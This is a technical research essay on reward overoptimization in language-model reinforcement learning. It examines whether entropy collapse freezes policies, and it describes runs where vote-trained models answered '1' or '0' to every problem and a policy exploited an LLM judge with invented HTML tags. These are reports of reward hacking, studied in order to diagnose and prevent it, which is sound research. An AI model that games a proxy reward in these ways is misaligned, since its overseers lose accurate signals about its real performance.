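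Leaving zero-variance groups out of the batch also raised the ceiling, even though such groups contribute no gradient. Permanently dropping any prompt that the policy solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised it too. Both results suggest that part of the plateau came from batches with too few informative groups.

Entropy fell in all their runs but did not determine the result. The runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 followed nearly the same entropy curve step by step, yet the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks throughout. If low entropy alone had caused the plateau, the two runs should have levelled off at about the same height.

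Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, nevertheless attribute the plateau mainly to entropy collapse. Their method, Entrocraft, steers entropy by discarding some sampled responses. It drops responses with positive advantages when entropy is too low and those with negative advantages when entropy is too high. They report that performance kept improving for up to four times as long before it levelled off. This is good evidence that low entropy can cause an earlier plateau. But performance still levelled off eventually, so the result does not contradict the finding that other limits exist.

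Some of those limits come from the training problems. The ZAYA1-8B developers could usually trace a plateau to prompts that were too easy, prompts that the policy had almost no chance of solving, or flaws in the data or checker that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

A run against a flawed proxy could stall for the same reasons, with proxy reward leveling off below its maximum and gold reward leveling off with it. A larger batch or better numerical precision might then make proxy reward rise again and gold reward fall again. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, proxy reward was still rising within the range they measured, so those runs had not yet stalled in this way.

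Gold reward can also fall without overoptimization. In Khatri and colleagues' runs at a batch size of 768, the reward was correct throughout, but performance typically degraded once 10 to 15 per cent of responses exceeded the length limit, and it did not recover without intervention.

### What training logs should show

Gold reward alone is not enough to tell these causes apart, but the usual training logs can narrow them down. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide based on small runs, recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length when entropy collapses. If the solve rate is flat but reward is nonzero, it recommends first checking whether the policy can do the task at all and how sparse the reward is.

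The table shows the pattern to expect if only one cause is at work. The columns for scarce preference data and for gold reward at its floor assume that the proxy is a learned reward model.

| | KL penalty | Scarce preference data | Gold reward at its floor | Binary proxy at its maximum | Saturation with a correct reward | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance | Level | Can keep growing | Can keep growing | Level | Slow growth | Level |
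| KL between successive policies | Small, mostly noise | Normal | Normal | Near zero | Small, mostly noise | Near zero |
| Entropy | Steady, above zero | Any level | Any level | Any level | Usually low | Near zero |
| Gradient norm | Normal, but batches cancel out | Normal | Normal | Near zero | Mostly noise | Near zero |
| Share of zero-variance groups | Low | Low | Low | Near 100%, at the top score | High: prompts always or never solved | Near 100%, at any score |
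| Proxy reward | Level | Level or rising | Rising | At its maximum | Level, below its maximum | Level |
| Gold reward | Level at any value | Level at or above its starting value | Zero or chance level | Level at any value | Level, close to proxy reward | Level at any value |

In the freeze column, entropy means answer entropy if only the final answer counts, and response entropy otherwise. Apart from its entropy, a run with a binary proxy at its maximum looks much like a freeze. The two can occur together if the policy earns the maximum with a single answer.

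KL between successive policies can detect changes that leave the policy's distance from the initial policy the same. Comparing checkpoints at several spacings also helps separate noise from real movement. As with KL from the initial policy, the KL between checkpoints grows with the square of the spacing if the policy moves steadily, and linearly if it follows a random walk. If the policy only fluctuates around a fixed point, the KL is about the same at every spacing.

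### Restarting from the plateau

The most direct test of the freeze hypothesis is to take a checkpoint from the plateau, restore its entropy, and continue training against the same proxy. If low entropy was keeping the policy from changing, KL distance and proxy reward should start to rise again, and gold reward should resume falling.

The simplest way to add entropy is to sample at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each token's probability with its square root, then rescales them to sum to 1. If one token has nearly all the probability, an alternative at one in a million rises to about one in a thousand. A temporary entropy bonus is another option. Li and colleagues' filter can move entropy to a target within a few steps, but it works by choosing between responses with positive and negative advantages. In a complete freeze every advantage is zero, so the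 filter would have no such responses to choose between.

Extra randomness can lower gold reward by itself, because the policy makes more mistakes. One control is to raise the entropy by the same amount without further training. Experimenters should also measure gold reward at the original sampling temperature in all branches. A drop in gold reward caused by randomness alone should appear immediately and shrink as entropy decreases again. If the policy has found a worse exploit, the drop should grow during training while proxy reward rises.

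A second control should be a restart without added entropy, since resetting the optimizer can itself change the course of the run. Khatri and colleagues saw restarts have this effect with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, which sometimes diverged in the middle of training. Restarting from a stable checkpoint rescued their 8-billion-parameter runs, but repeated restarts did not rescue Llama 4 Scout.

If gold reward stays level after the restart, the other measurements help explain why. Growing KL distance would suggest a floor on the gold scale or the limits of the preference data, while constant KL distance at high entropy would suggest a penalty or a proxy reward that has reached its maximum. If entropy quickly collapses and the policy returns to the same exploit, the test is inconclusive, because the policy may not have had time to sample a higher-scoring one. The experimenters would then have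 to keep entropy high for longer.

Li and colleagues ran experiments close to this test, but they controlled entropy throughout training and aimed to prolong improvement. Testing the freeze hypothesis requires the same kind of entropy control in a run whose gold reward has already peaked and fallen.

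## Runs that settled on one answer for every prompt

Majority-vote training rewards a response for matching the most common answer, so a policy can earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could do this by writing "0" for every mathematics problem.

Two language models came very close to settling on one answer for every prompt. The problems have known correct answers, so experimenters could measure gold reward as well as the vote.

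### How a vote acts on a single problem

Suppose that a policy gives several different answers to a problem, and call the most likely one $m$. In a large group of samples, $m$ wins every vote, so it earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. The average reward is then $p_m$, the probability of $m$. This gives $m$ an advantage of $1-p_m$ and every other answer an advantage of $-p_m$. Under the plain policy-gradient update, the logit gap between $m$ and another answer $b$ therefore grows at the rate

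$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_m}{p_b} = p_m(1-p_m) + p_m\,p_b$$

Both terms are positive, so the answer that starts out most likely never loses its lead, and its probability approaches 1. With only two possible answers and exact gradients, that probability takes about 53 time units to rise from 60 to 99 per cent, and another 450 to reach 99.9 per cent.

When groups are small, chance affects which answer wins the majority vote. If the two answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the less likely one wins about 9 per cent of votes taken over 32 samples. At 90 and 10 per cent, it wins about one vote in a billion. An unlucky vote can therefore change the outcome early in the run, but not once the policy has largely settled.

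If the policy learned each problem separately, average accuracy would therefore level off at the accuracy of the initial policy's majority vote. That is normally higher than the average accuracy at the start of training, so a freeze would have no overoptimization to interrupt.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) report a similar but less extreme case in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without using the correct answers. Accuracy and agreement among sampled responses both levelled off quickly. By the end, the policy gave the same response each time it was sampled on nearly any one problem, but the answers still differed between problems, and accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that training had stopped producing useful gradients.

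This is the best candidate for a real freeze among the vote-trained runs, and the behaviour it preserved was mostly good. The policy's majority-vote accuracy ended slightly above the initial model's, which the calculation does not allow, and the gains were larger on larger test sets. Some learning must have carried over between problems, which separate logits for each problem cannot represent.

### A run that answered 1 to everything

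The same sharing of weights can also spread a bad answer. In their main experiments, Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three larger sets of mathematics problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 responses per problem. They used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other 31 responses from each response's reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. If one response disagrees with the other 31, it gets an advantage of −1, and each of the others gets 0.03. GRPO would give them −5.6 and 0.18, so RLOO's signal fades faster as the answers converge.

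The run on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems mostly from a competition-training website, is a clear case of overoptimization. Accuracy on three held-out competition sets at first rose about as fast as in a run trained on correct answers. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the initial model's accuracy and 75 per cent of the final accuracy of the run with correct answers. It then fell sharply, and at the same point agreement among the responses and KL distance both jumped.

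By step 1,200, the policy put the number 1 in the answer box for every prompt. One prompt asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is 8. Before training, the model began its answer by defining the range of possible squares. After training, it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

A policy that always answers 1 is correct only on problems whose answer is 1. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so its accuracy there must be close to zero. The plateau occurs because accuracy cannot fall below zero, whether or not the policy is still changing. Gold reward has therefore settled at about the worst possible level.

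The fall in accuracy also looks more like a single change across the whole policy than a gradual decline on one problem after another. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, and Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point by validating on only 1 per cent of the DAPO problems.

The answer 1 could win votes on hard problems where it is wrong because the policy's other answers are scattered. For example, if the policy guesses 1 in a fifth of its responses and spreads the rest evenly over 80 other answers, 1 gets about six of 32 votes and nearly always wins. Training then makes 1 more likely on that problem and, because the policy uses the same weights for every problem, on others too, where it may also start winning votes. On easy problems, the correct answer's lead is too large for this to happen, at least initially. This explanation is an inference, but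 it fits the finding that the difficult DAPO set led to an earlier collapse than the easier MATH set.

### High token entropy with answer entropy near zero

After the collapse on DAPO, the policy wrote nearly random tokens around its fixed answer, so token entropy was very high even though answer entropy was close to zero. This does not fit the freeze hypothesis's starting claim that policy entropy falls towards zero.

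Training logs can be misleading here, because Shafayat and colleagues report KL distance as an average per token and the printed responses after the collapse contain only a few tokens. The following figures are hypothetical but show how much the length matters:

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 600 tokens | 10 tokens |
| KL distance per token | 0.02 nats | 5 nats |
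| KL distance per response | 12 nats | 50 nats |
| Token entropy | 0.25 nats | 8 nats |
| Response entropy | 150 nats | 80 nats |

KL distance per token rises 250-fold, but KL distance per response rises only about fourfold. Token entropy rises while response entropy falls. The fitted gold-reward curve uses nats per response, so a jump in KL per token cannot be placed directly on it.

KL distance per response also combines two different kinds of change. Let $a$ be the final answer and $y$ the whole response. Then

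$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}}_{\text{change in the answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid a)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid a)\big)}_{\text{change in the text around them}}$$

For a policy that always answers 1, the first term is constant. It is 4.6 nats if the initial policy answered 1 in 1 per cent of its responses. The second term can be any size. It would be zero for a policy that copied only the initial policy's responses that ended in 1. That policy would earn the same vote reward and have the same near-zero accuracy as one that writes random words before the 1.

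The answer can therefore stay the same while the text around it keeps changing. KL distance could keep growing after gold reward plateaus, with no effect on accuracy. This also means the same total loss of accuracy can occur at a KL distance of 5 nats or of several hundred.

The vote does not reward random text, but it may have stopped constraining the reasoning once the answer no longer depended on it. Updates that strengthened the answer could then have disrupted the text before it, because the same weights produce both. Short responses also had an advantage, because some of the initial model's responses reached the 3,072-token limit before giving an answer.

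The run included a KL penalty on the reward, but its coefficient of 0.001 was far too small to prevent the exploit. Raising agreement from 50 to 100 per cent adds 0.5 to the average reward, enough to offset the penalty for another 500 nats of KL divergence. Once all the answers agree, the penalty is the only remaining source of differences between rewards. If one response has a log-probability ratio 10 nats lower than another, its reward is 0.01 higher. Adam can turn even small gradients into sizeable steps if they are consistent.

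The remaining pressure would favour ordinary text that ends in the same answer, so in a much longer run KL distance might fall while accuracy stays near zero. Shafayat and colleagues' text describes the jump in KL distance but not how it changed afterwards. The run is therefore good evidence that the policy settled on one answer, but weak evidence that it stopped changing.

### The answer 0 after sensible reasoning

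*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describes a similar exploit with very different text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 physics, chemistry and biology problems. They used sixteen responses to each problem for the vote and the first eight of those for the GRPO update. The KL coefficient was again 0.001, and there was no entropy bonus.

Benchmark scores rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a sucrose solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another response it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel under a given torque and resistance. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both prompts, and both responses earned a reward of 1.0 because every other response also gave 0.

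The policy had evidently kept some ability to solve the problems, although its measured accuracy did not reflect this. The change in the answers may also have required little KL distance. If the initial policy would have written 0 after such reasoning one time in 10,000, always writing 0 adds 9.2 nats of KL distance. In the fitted curve for learned reward models, gold reward falls gradually over a range of distances, whereas here a change to one part of the response could remove all of it.

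Such a fixed answer would be hard to train away. Even if the experimenters replaced the vote with the answer key at this stage, all the answers in each group would still get the same reward until the policy sampled an answer other than 0.

These two responses show the exploit at one checkpoint, but not whether the policy was still changing. The reasoning could have kept drifting without affecting the vote. Gold reward was near its floor either way, since few science problems have 0 as their answer.

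### Which vote-trained runs collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the small AIME 2024 run kept its accuracy because it had few problems. The policy soon settles on an answer to each of the 30 problems, and the training signal disappears. With a large set, new problems keep pushing the policy towards greater agreement until it finds one answer that works for all of them. Their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B only partly fit this explanation. The step counts in the table assume their standard 16 problems per step.

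| Training problems | Number | Steps per pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 17,398 | about 1,090 | Accuracy peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | Collapse after more than two passes, or 1,500 steps |
| Easiest third of DAPO | about 5,800 | about 360 | No collapse in three passes, or about 1,090 steps |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | about 57 | No collapse in ten passes, or about 570 steps |
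| AIME 2024 | 30 | about 2 | One response to nearly every problem, with accuracy still high |

On DAPO, accuracy peaked before the policy had seen every problem once, which is consistent with the idea that new problems matter. But the MATH run collapsed only on problems it had already seen. Rahman and colleagues' science run used 64 problems per step, so it had repeated its 1,024 problems more than 30 times by the time it collapsed. Collapse therefore does not require a constant supply of new problems.

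The historical AIME run's ten passes amount to only about 570 steps, roughly where the DAPO run peaked, so a longer run might still have collapsed. With the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, results on historical AIME were mixed, training on MATH remained stable, and training on DAPO again led to collapse.

Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the number of problems. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO in two ways, by how often the base model was right and by how often its answers agreed. Neither subset led to collapse, even though the runs were about as long as a full pass over DAPO. KL distance ended only slightly higher than in a run with correct answers, and agreement settled at around 0.9.

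They suspect that such high agreement left too little signal for the policy to learn the exploit. Whether it did depends on how agreement was distributed across problems. If it was 90 per cent on every problem, only 3 per cent of groups would be unanimous, and the reward's standard deviation would be 0.3, more than half the maximum. If most problems had complete agreement and a few had very little, most groups would have given no signal. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still lead to collapse, so this run may have delayed collapse rather than reached a stable end point.

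The model's earlier training matters too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only one of the original models to hold up under voting, and it had been trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics benchmarks even as its training reward rose.

They then pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this preparation, the model improved under the vote reward. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone after the same pretraining did not help. They attribute the difference to reasoning that supports the final answer, as judged by another language model. This fits the science run, where the final answer no longer followed from the reasoning, but the evidence is a correlation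 across two fine-tuning methods and does not directly test why collapse occurs.

Response diversity did not predict the outcome. In runs on eight mathematics problems with correct rewards, the Llama model reached its highest training reward earlier than the Qwen models, even though its responses used a wider range of approaches. A policy's responses can therefore stop differing in reward while they still vary widely in content.

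Vote-trained models can also perform well at the end of an ordinary run. In the comparison by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, a vote-trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 67.8 per cent on 500 MATH problems, against 67.4 per cent when trained using GRPO with correct answers. A final score like this is little help in predicting what would happen in a run several times as long.

### Fixed labels, including wrong ones

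A vote changes whenever the policy does, unlike the fixed reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. As the answer 1 becomes more common, the proxy gives it higher rewards, which makes it more common still.

Shafayat and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback by taking majority votes from the initial model once and keeping them as labels throughout training. Performance was about as good as with fresh votes, and training was much more stable. The fixed labels contained the initial model's mistakes, but the labels differed from one problem to another, so a policy that always answered 1 would have earned a reward only on problems whose stored label was 1.

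A large share of fixed labels can be wrong without doing much harm. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer among 96 responses. Qwen models kept most of their gains on mathematics and science problems with up to 70 per cent of the labels replaced. The Llama models got worse on the same subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

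The collapse therefore comes from updating the vote as the policy changes, which lets one answer take over across problems, and not from wrong majority answers alone. This makes the vote-trained runs weak evidence about the shape of the tail under a fixed reward model. Their sudden falls and later plateaus neither confirm nor refute the fitted curve.

### Rewards for the policy's own confidence

Another way to train without correct answers is to reward the policy for being confident. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three versions using GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems. One rewards low average token entropy, and another rewards a high average log-probability for the tokens in the response. The third rewards high self-certainty, which is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the policy's next-token distribution.

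These rewards train a policy to reduce its entropy, so these runs should be a good test of whether low entropy reliably stops a policy from changing. Accuracy kept changing, rising for about 20 steps and then declining, eventually below that of the initial model. In some runs training collapsed, with extremely large gradient norms and a sudden drop in response length. A frozen policy should have very small gradients, so those runs were clearly not frozen when they collapsed.

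Much of the early gain came from formatting. On a test of about 500 problems, Qwen2.5-3B initially gave 291 correct answers, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it gave 289 correct answers, nearly all in the right format. After 40 steps it gave 261, according to the paper's detailed counts. The paper's text gives 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in those counts. Mathematical ability had therefore not improved even when measured accuracy peaked.

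Zhang and colleagues link the decline to overconfidence. The policy used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in the reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 by step 20 and then hardly changed, which may mean that the use of these words had stabilized, but not necessarily that the rest of the policy had.

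They also mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version to vary the starting entropy. Mixtures that started at about 0.49 nats per token or above improved, while those at 0.44 or below improved little or not at all. This resembles the first part of the freeze hypothesis because low-entropy models gained less from training. The result doesn't show that low entropy protects against losses, and the paper reports that instruction-tuned models, which had lower entropy than their base versions, tended to get worse under these rewards.

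A reward for low entropy reaches its maximum of zero when the policy is deterministic, whereas self-certainty has no maximum. When one token already has nearly all the probability, raising its logit by 1 lowers the log-probability of every other token by about 1, so self-certainty rises by about 1, even when the entropy is already one millionth of a nat. A policy can therefore keep increasing this reward without noticeably changing its output.

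Under this reward, as with a learned reward model, GRPO is certain to lose its signal only when the responses match word for word, whereas a vote gives no signal once the final answers match.

Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting they tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable under voting, collapsed on mathematics after about 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues had found that accuracy kept improving for Qwen2.5-Math, possibly because their runs were shorter. Neither group found a lasting plateau after the decline, so confidence rewards give no clear example of a freeze that protected gold reward.

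## Entropy and overoptimization against learned reward models

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold-reward curve to policies trained against a fixed, learned reward model. Vote-trained runs are a poor guide to this setting because a learned reward model keeps providing a training signal after the policy's answers agree.

Two papers on entropy and overoptimization against learned reward models disagree. In one, rewarding entropy did not prevent overoptimization, but penalizing it sometimes did. The other claims that policies that start with low entropy exploit proxy rewards faster, but its measurements don't support this.

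### An entropy term in place of the KL penalty

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which open Pythia models were trained to summarize Reddit posts. SimPO, an offline method that works well without comparing the policy to its starting point, can be derived from a reward for entropy. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether rewarding entropy also works when the policy generates its own training responses.

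Standard RLHF adjusts the proxy reward $\hat r(y)$ with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus:

$$\hat r(y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \hat r(y) - \frac{\kappa}{|y|}\log \pi(y)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The average of $-\log\pi(y)/|y|$ is roughly the token entropy, so the reward rises by about $\kappa$ for each nat of it. They tried $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.5, and also reversed the sign to penalize entropy. They trained with RLOO for about one pass through the data in each run, and summaries had at most 53 tokens. To measure quality, they had GPT-4o-mini compare the summaries with reference summaries.

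| Model | Learning rate | Entropy rewarded | Entropy penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimized at every $\kappa$ | Stable at $\kappa$ = 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Pythia 1B | $10^{-7}$ | Reasonably good, but no better than with $\kappa$ = 0 | Not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Severely overoptimized | No stable improvement |

With a well-chosen KL penalty, the 1B and 2.8B models both trained well at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, reaching win rates of 50 to 55 per cent, compared with 30 to 35 per cent before reinforcement learning. At the lower learning rate, the 1B model also reached about 50 per cent with neither an entropy term nor a KL penalty, so its improvement with an entropy bonus cannot be attributed to the bonus. The 2.8B model ended no better than it started under any entropy bonus, even at one-twentieth of the learning rate that worked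 with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün also trained a 6.9B model and logged its reward, entropy and KL distance, but they base their conclusions mainly on the two smaller models.

Entropy declined in the runs that ended well and rose in the overoptimized ones. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the freeze hypothesis, in which overoptimization and entropy collapse occur together. The pattern does fit the rise in entropy expected while a policy adopts an initially rare exploit.

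### Whether the entropy or the missing KL penalty was to blame

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that entropy makes reward hacking worse, but their runs rewarded entropy without penalizing text that the initial policy would rarely write. A KL penalty does both.

Suppose that an ordinary response and a string of random words have the same length and proxy reward, but the initial policy gives the first a probability of $e^{-60}$ and the second a probability of $e^{-200}$. The best policy under a KL penalty makes the ordinary response $e^{140}$ times as likely as the random one. The best policy under an entropy bonus makes them equally likely, because the initial policy does not appear in the objective.

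The entropy bonus is also much weaker than the KL penalty. The bonus is divided by response length, and the penalty is not. In a 53-token summary, one extra nat of KL divergence per token lowers the reward by $53 \times 0.05 = 2.65$ at the standard KL coefficient of 0.05. One extra nat of entropy per token adds at most 0.5, and only 0.01 at the smallest $\kappa$. At that setting, even a change from complete certainty to a uniform choice among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would add about 0.11, while proxy rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. The 1B model still overoptimized at the higher learning rate, so the entropy bonus cannot have been the main cause in that run.

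Another comparison suggests that the missing penalty caused the overoptimization. Çağatan and Akgün describe two KL-penalized runs that differed only in the KL coefficient. One had a high win rate and the other overoptimized, so weakening the penalty was enough to cause overoptimization.

At larger values of $\kappa$, the bonus may have made matters worse. At $\kappa = 0.5$, going from 1 to 8 nats per token would add 3.5 to the reward, enough to outweigh a much lower proxy score for random text. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the missing penalty. It would be useful to test an entropy bonus in a run with an effective KL penalty, keeping the penalty on unusual text at the same strength.

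### How the policy moved while its entropy fell

The successful 1B runs are more informative about the freeze hypothesis than the failures. Their entropy fell, but their KL distance from the initial policy kept growing almost linearly, and the KL divergence between successive policies grew even as the learning rate declined. Lower entropy therefore did not slow the policy's rate of change over the measured range. As far as the paper describes them, the policies were not close to deterministic, so these runs don't show what happens once entropy has collapsed completely.

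Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the larger changes came from sharper gradients. That can only be part of the explanation, because Adam's rescaling cancels a lasting increase in gradient size. The updates may also have become more consistent, or the policy's outputs more sensitive to small changes in its weights.

They also tried to slow the 2.8B model by reducing PPO's clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.0001, but it still overoptimized. Each batch of 64 responses went through four passes in groups of 16, giving 16 updates. At the first update, the probability ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the policy can still move, however low the limit is. This repeats with every batch, which helps explain the overoptimization.

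Under the entropy bonus, the 1B and 2.8B models ended at almost the same KL distance, but only the 2.8B model collapsed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies of two sizes reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues used the same reward models for both policy sizes, which may explain the difference. A KL distance that is safe in one training setup can be far past the peak in another.

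### Penalizing entropy

The runs that penalized entropy are the best evidence that low entropy protects against overoptimization of a learned reward model. At the learning rate where every entropy bonus failed, a penalty with $\kappa = 0.05$ gave the 1B model a win rate competitive with that of KL-penalized training, and its KL distance stayed bounded. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stopped it from improving.

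This is what the freeze hypothesis predicts if a stronger entropy penalty makes the policy stop earlier. The objective does not favor policies near the starting point. A deterministic policy has zero entropy and incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy under this objective always produces the response with the highest proxy reward. If that response is an exploit, the penalized objective has the same worst case as the unpenalized one. Any protection must come from the path of training, for example if the policy becomes too deterministic to discover the exploit.

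But the 2.8B model did not get the same protection. Coefficients below 0.05 stalled its proxy reward and left its win rate at or below the starting value, while coefficients of 0.1 or more eventually led to overoptimization. The smaller model showed the reverse pattern, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A strong penalty might push the policy towards repetitive text, which is easy to make predictable, but that would not explain why weak penalties stalled learning.

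Each setting had only one run, which lasted about one pass through the data and used a declining learning rate. The bound on the 1B model's KL distance could therefore be permanent, or it could be a long pause before another exploit. Continuing training at a constant learning rate would help distinguish the two.

### The claim that low-entropy policies are exploited faster

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training before reinforcement learning makes later reward hacking worse. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, setting the coefficient $\beta$, which keeps the policy near its starting point, to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. This $\beta$ plays the same role as the KL coefficient $\lambda$.

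They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on general preference data. The gold reward was accuracy on the mathematics problems. To measure damage, the paper divides each reward by its starting value, then takes the area between the two reward curves wherever the proxy is above the gold.

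| $\lambda$ | Area under the positive gap | Disagreement among reward models | Start of hacking | Entropy change during online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | Latest | about −0.004 nats |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | Middle | about 0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | Earliest | about +0.0025 nats |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a conservative policy's lower entropy makes its responses less diverse, that the reward models disagree more about these responses, and that training then exploits the disagreement sooner. If this were right, entropy collapse could speed up overoptimization instead of stopping it.

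The entropy differences are far too small to explain the differences in damage. All three policies began with a token entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82 nats, a difference of roughly 1 per cent, while the measured damage differed by a factor of 4.7. Nothing resembling entropy collapse appeared in these measurements, and the most conservative policy gained a little entropy during online training. The paper's formula also defines entropy as the model's uncertainty about the next token in the text of the problems, not in its own answers.

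### The sign of the entropy proposition

The theoretical part of Sahoo and colleagues' argument is a proposition that entropy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, but their proof shows the opposite. They start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, which is also DPO's target. They then find that the derivative of entropy with respect to $\lambda$ is zero or positive, which means entropy never falls as $\lambda$ increases. Raising $\lambda$ is like raising a temperature, in that differences in reward matter less and the probabilities become more even.

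Even this reversed result needs an assumption, because the proof leaves the initial policy out of the entropy formula. Keeping it gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\lambda^3} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi_0,\ r)}{\lambda^2}$$

with the variance and covariance taken over responses from $\pi_\lambda$. The variance term is never negative. The covariance term is negative when the reward favours responses that the initial policy seldom writes, and it can then outweigh the variance.

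For example, suppose the initial policy chooses between two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and one of them earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The initial entropy is 0.33 nats. If the common response earns the reward, entropy is 0.08 nats at $\lambda = 0.5$ and rises towards 0.33 as $\lambda$ grows. If the rare response earns it, entropy is 0.69 nats at $\lambda = 0.5$ and falls towards 0.33 as $\lambda$ grows. The proposition therefore holds in some cases, but not in general.

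In both cases, a very strong penalty keeps the policy almost unchanged, so its entropy approaches that of the initial policy. A conservative DPO policy mostly keeps whatever diversity the initial policy had, although the paper suggests that it is compressed into a narrow part of the initial distribution.

### Whether the measured gap stands without the proof

The measured order of the three runs does not depend on the proposition, so the error does not by itself refute the reported link between conservative training and reward hacking. The definition of the gap is a more serious problem:

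$$G(t) = \frac{\text{proxy}(t)}{|\text{proxy}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{\text{gold}(t)}{|\text{gold}(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is the rounding unit of 32-bit arithmetic, about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. If a run starts with a measured accuracy of zero, dividing by $\varepsilon$ turns a later accuracy of 36 per cent into about 3 million. The least conservative run had gaps as low as −3 million, which strongly suggests that it began with zero measured accuracy and then improved.

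Under the paper's definition, a negative gap means that gold reward has grown more than proxy reward, relative to their starting values. The paper nevertheless interprets negative gaps as a sign that the proxy overestimates true performance. The area measure discards all negative gaps. In a run that starts with zero accuracy, the gap can be positive only at evaluations where accuracy is zero again, so the measure counts only those evaluations and ignores how much accuracy improved at the others.

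Dividing by the starting proxy reward causes a similar problem, since a reward model trained on comparisons has no meaningful zero. If two runs each gain 1 point of proxy reward, the ratio is 11 for a run that starts at 0.1 and 2 for one that starts at 1. Sahoo and colleagues use the same gap to identify the supposed start of hacking, setting the threshold at the 75th percentile of the gap's positive values.

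The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the starting policy. The online penalty was proportional to $\lambda$ too, so the versions differed in both phases of training. The paper reports a significance level below 0.05 for the predicted ordering, but with only three values of $\lambda$, results with no underlying trend would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

Disagreement among the reward models did increase with $\lambda$, and this measurement does not use the gap. However, the more conservative policies' responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, which contradicts the explanation in the paper's conclusion that low entropy pushed responses further away. The experiment provides no reliable evidence that low entropy either speeds up exploitation or prevents it.

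### Runs that continue past the peak

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the gradient when reward hacking began. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with another language model as the judge, which was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The policy learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Without regularization, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent. It rose instead to 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and to 67.8 per cent with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

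In the run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the gradient norm increased as reward hacking began. A freeze requires the gradient to shrink, so this policy was not freezing when its accuracy started to fall. The run used a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the increase cannot come from rescaling tiny differences between nearly equal scores.

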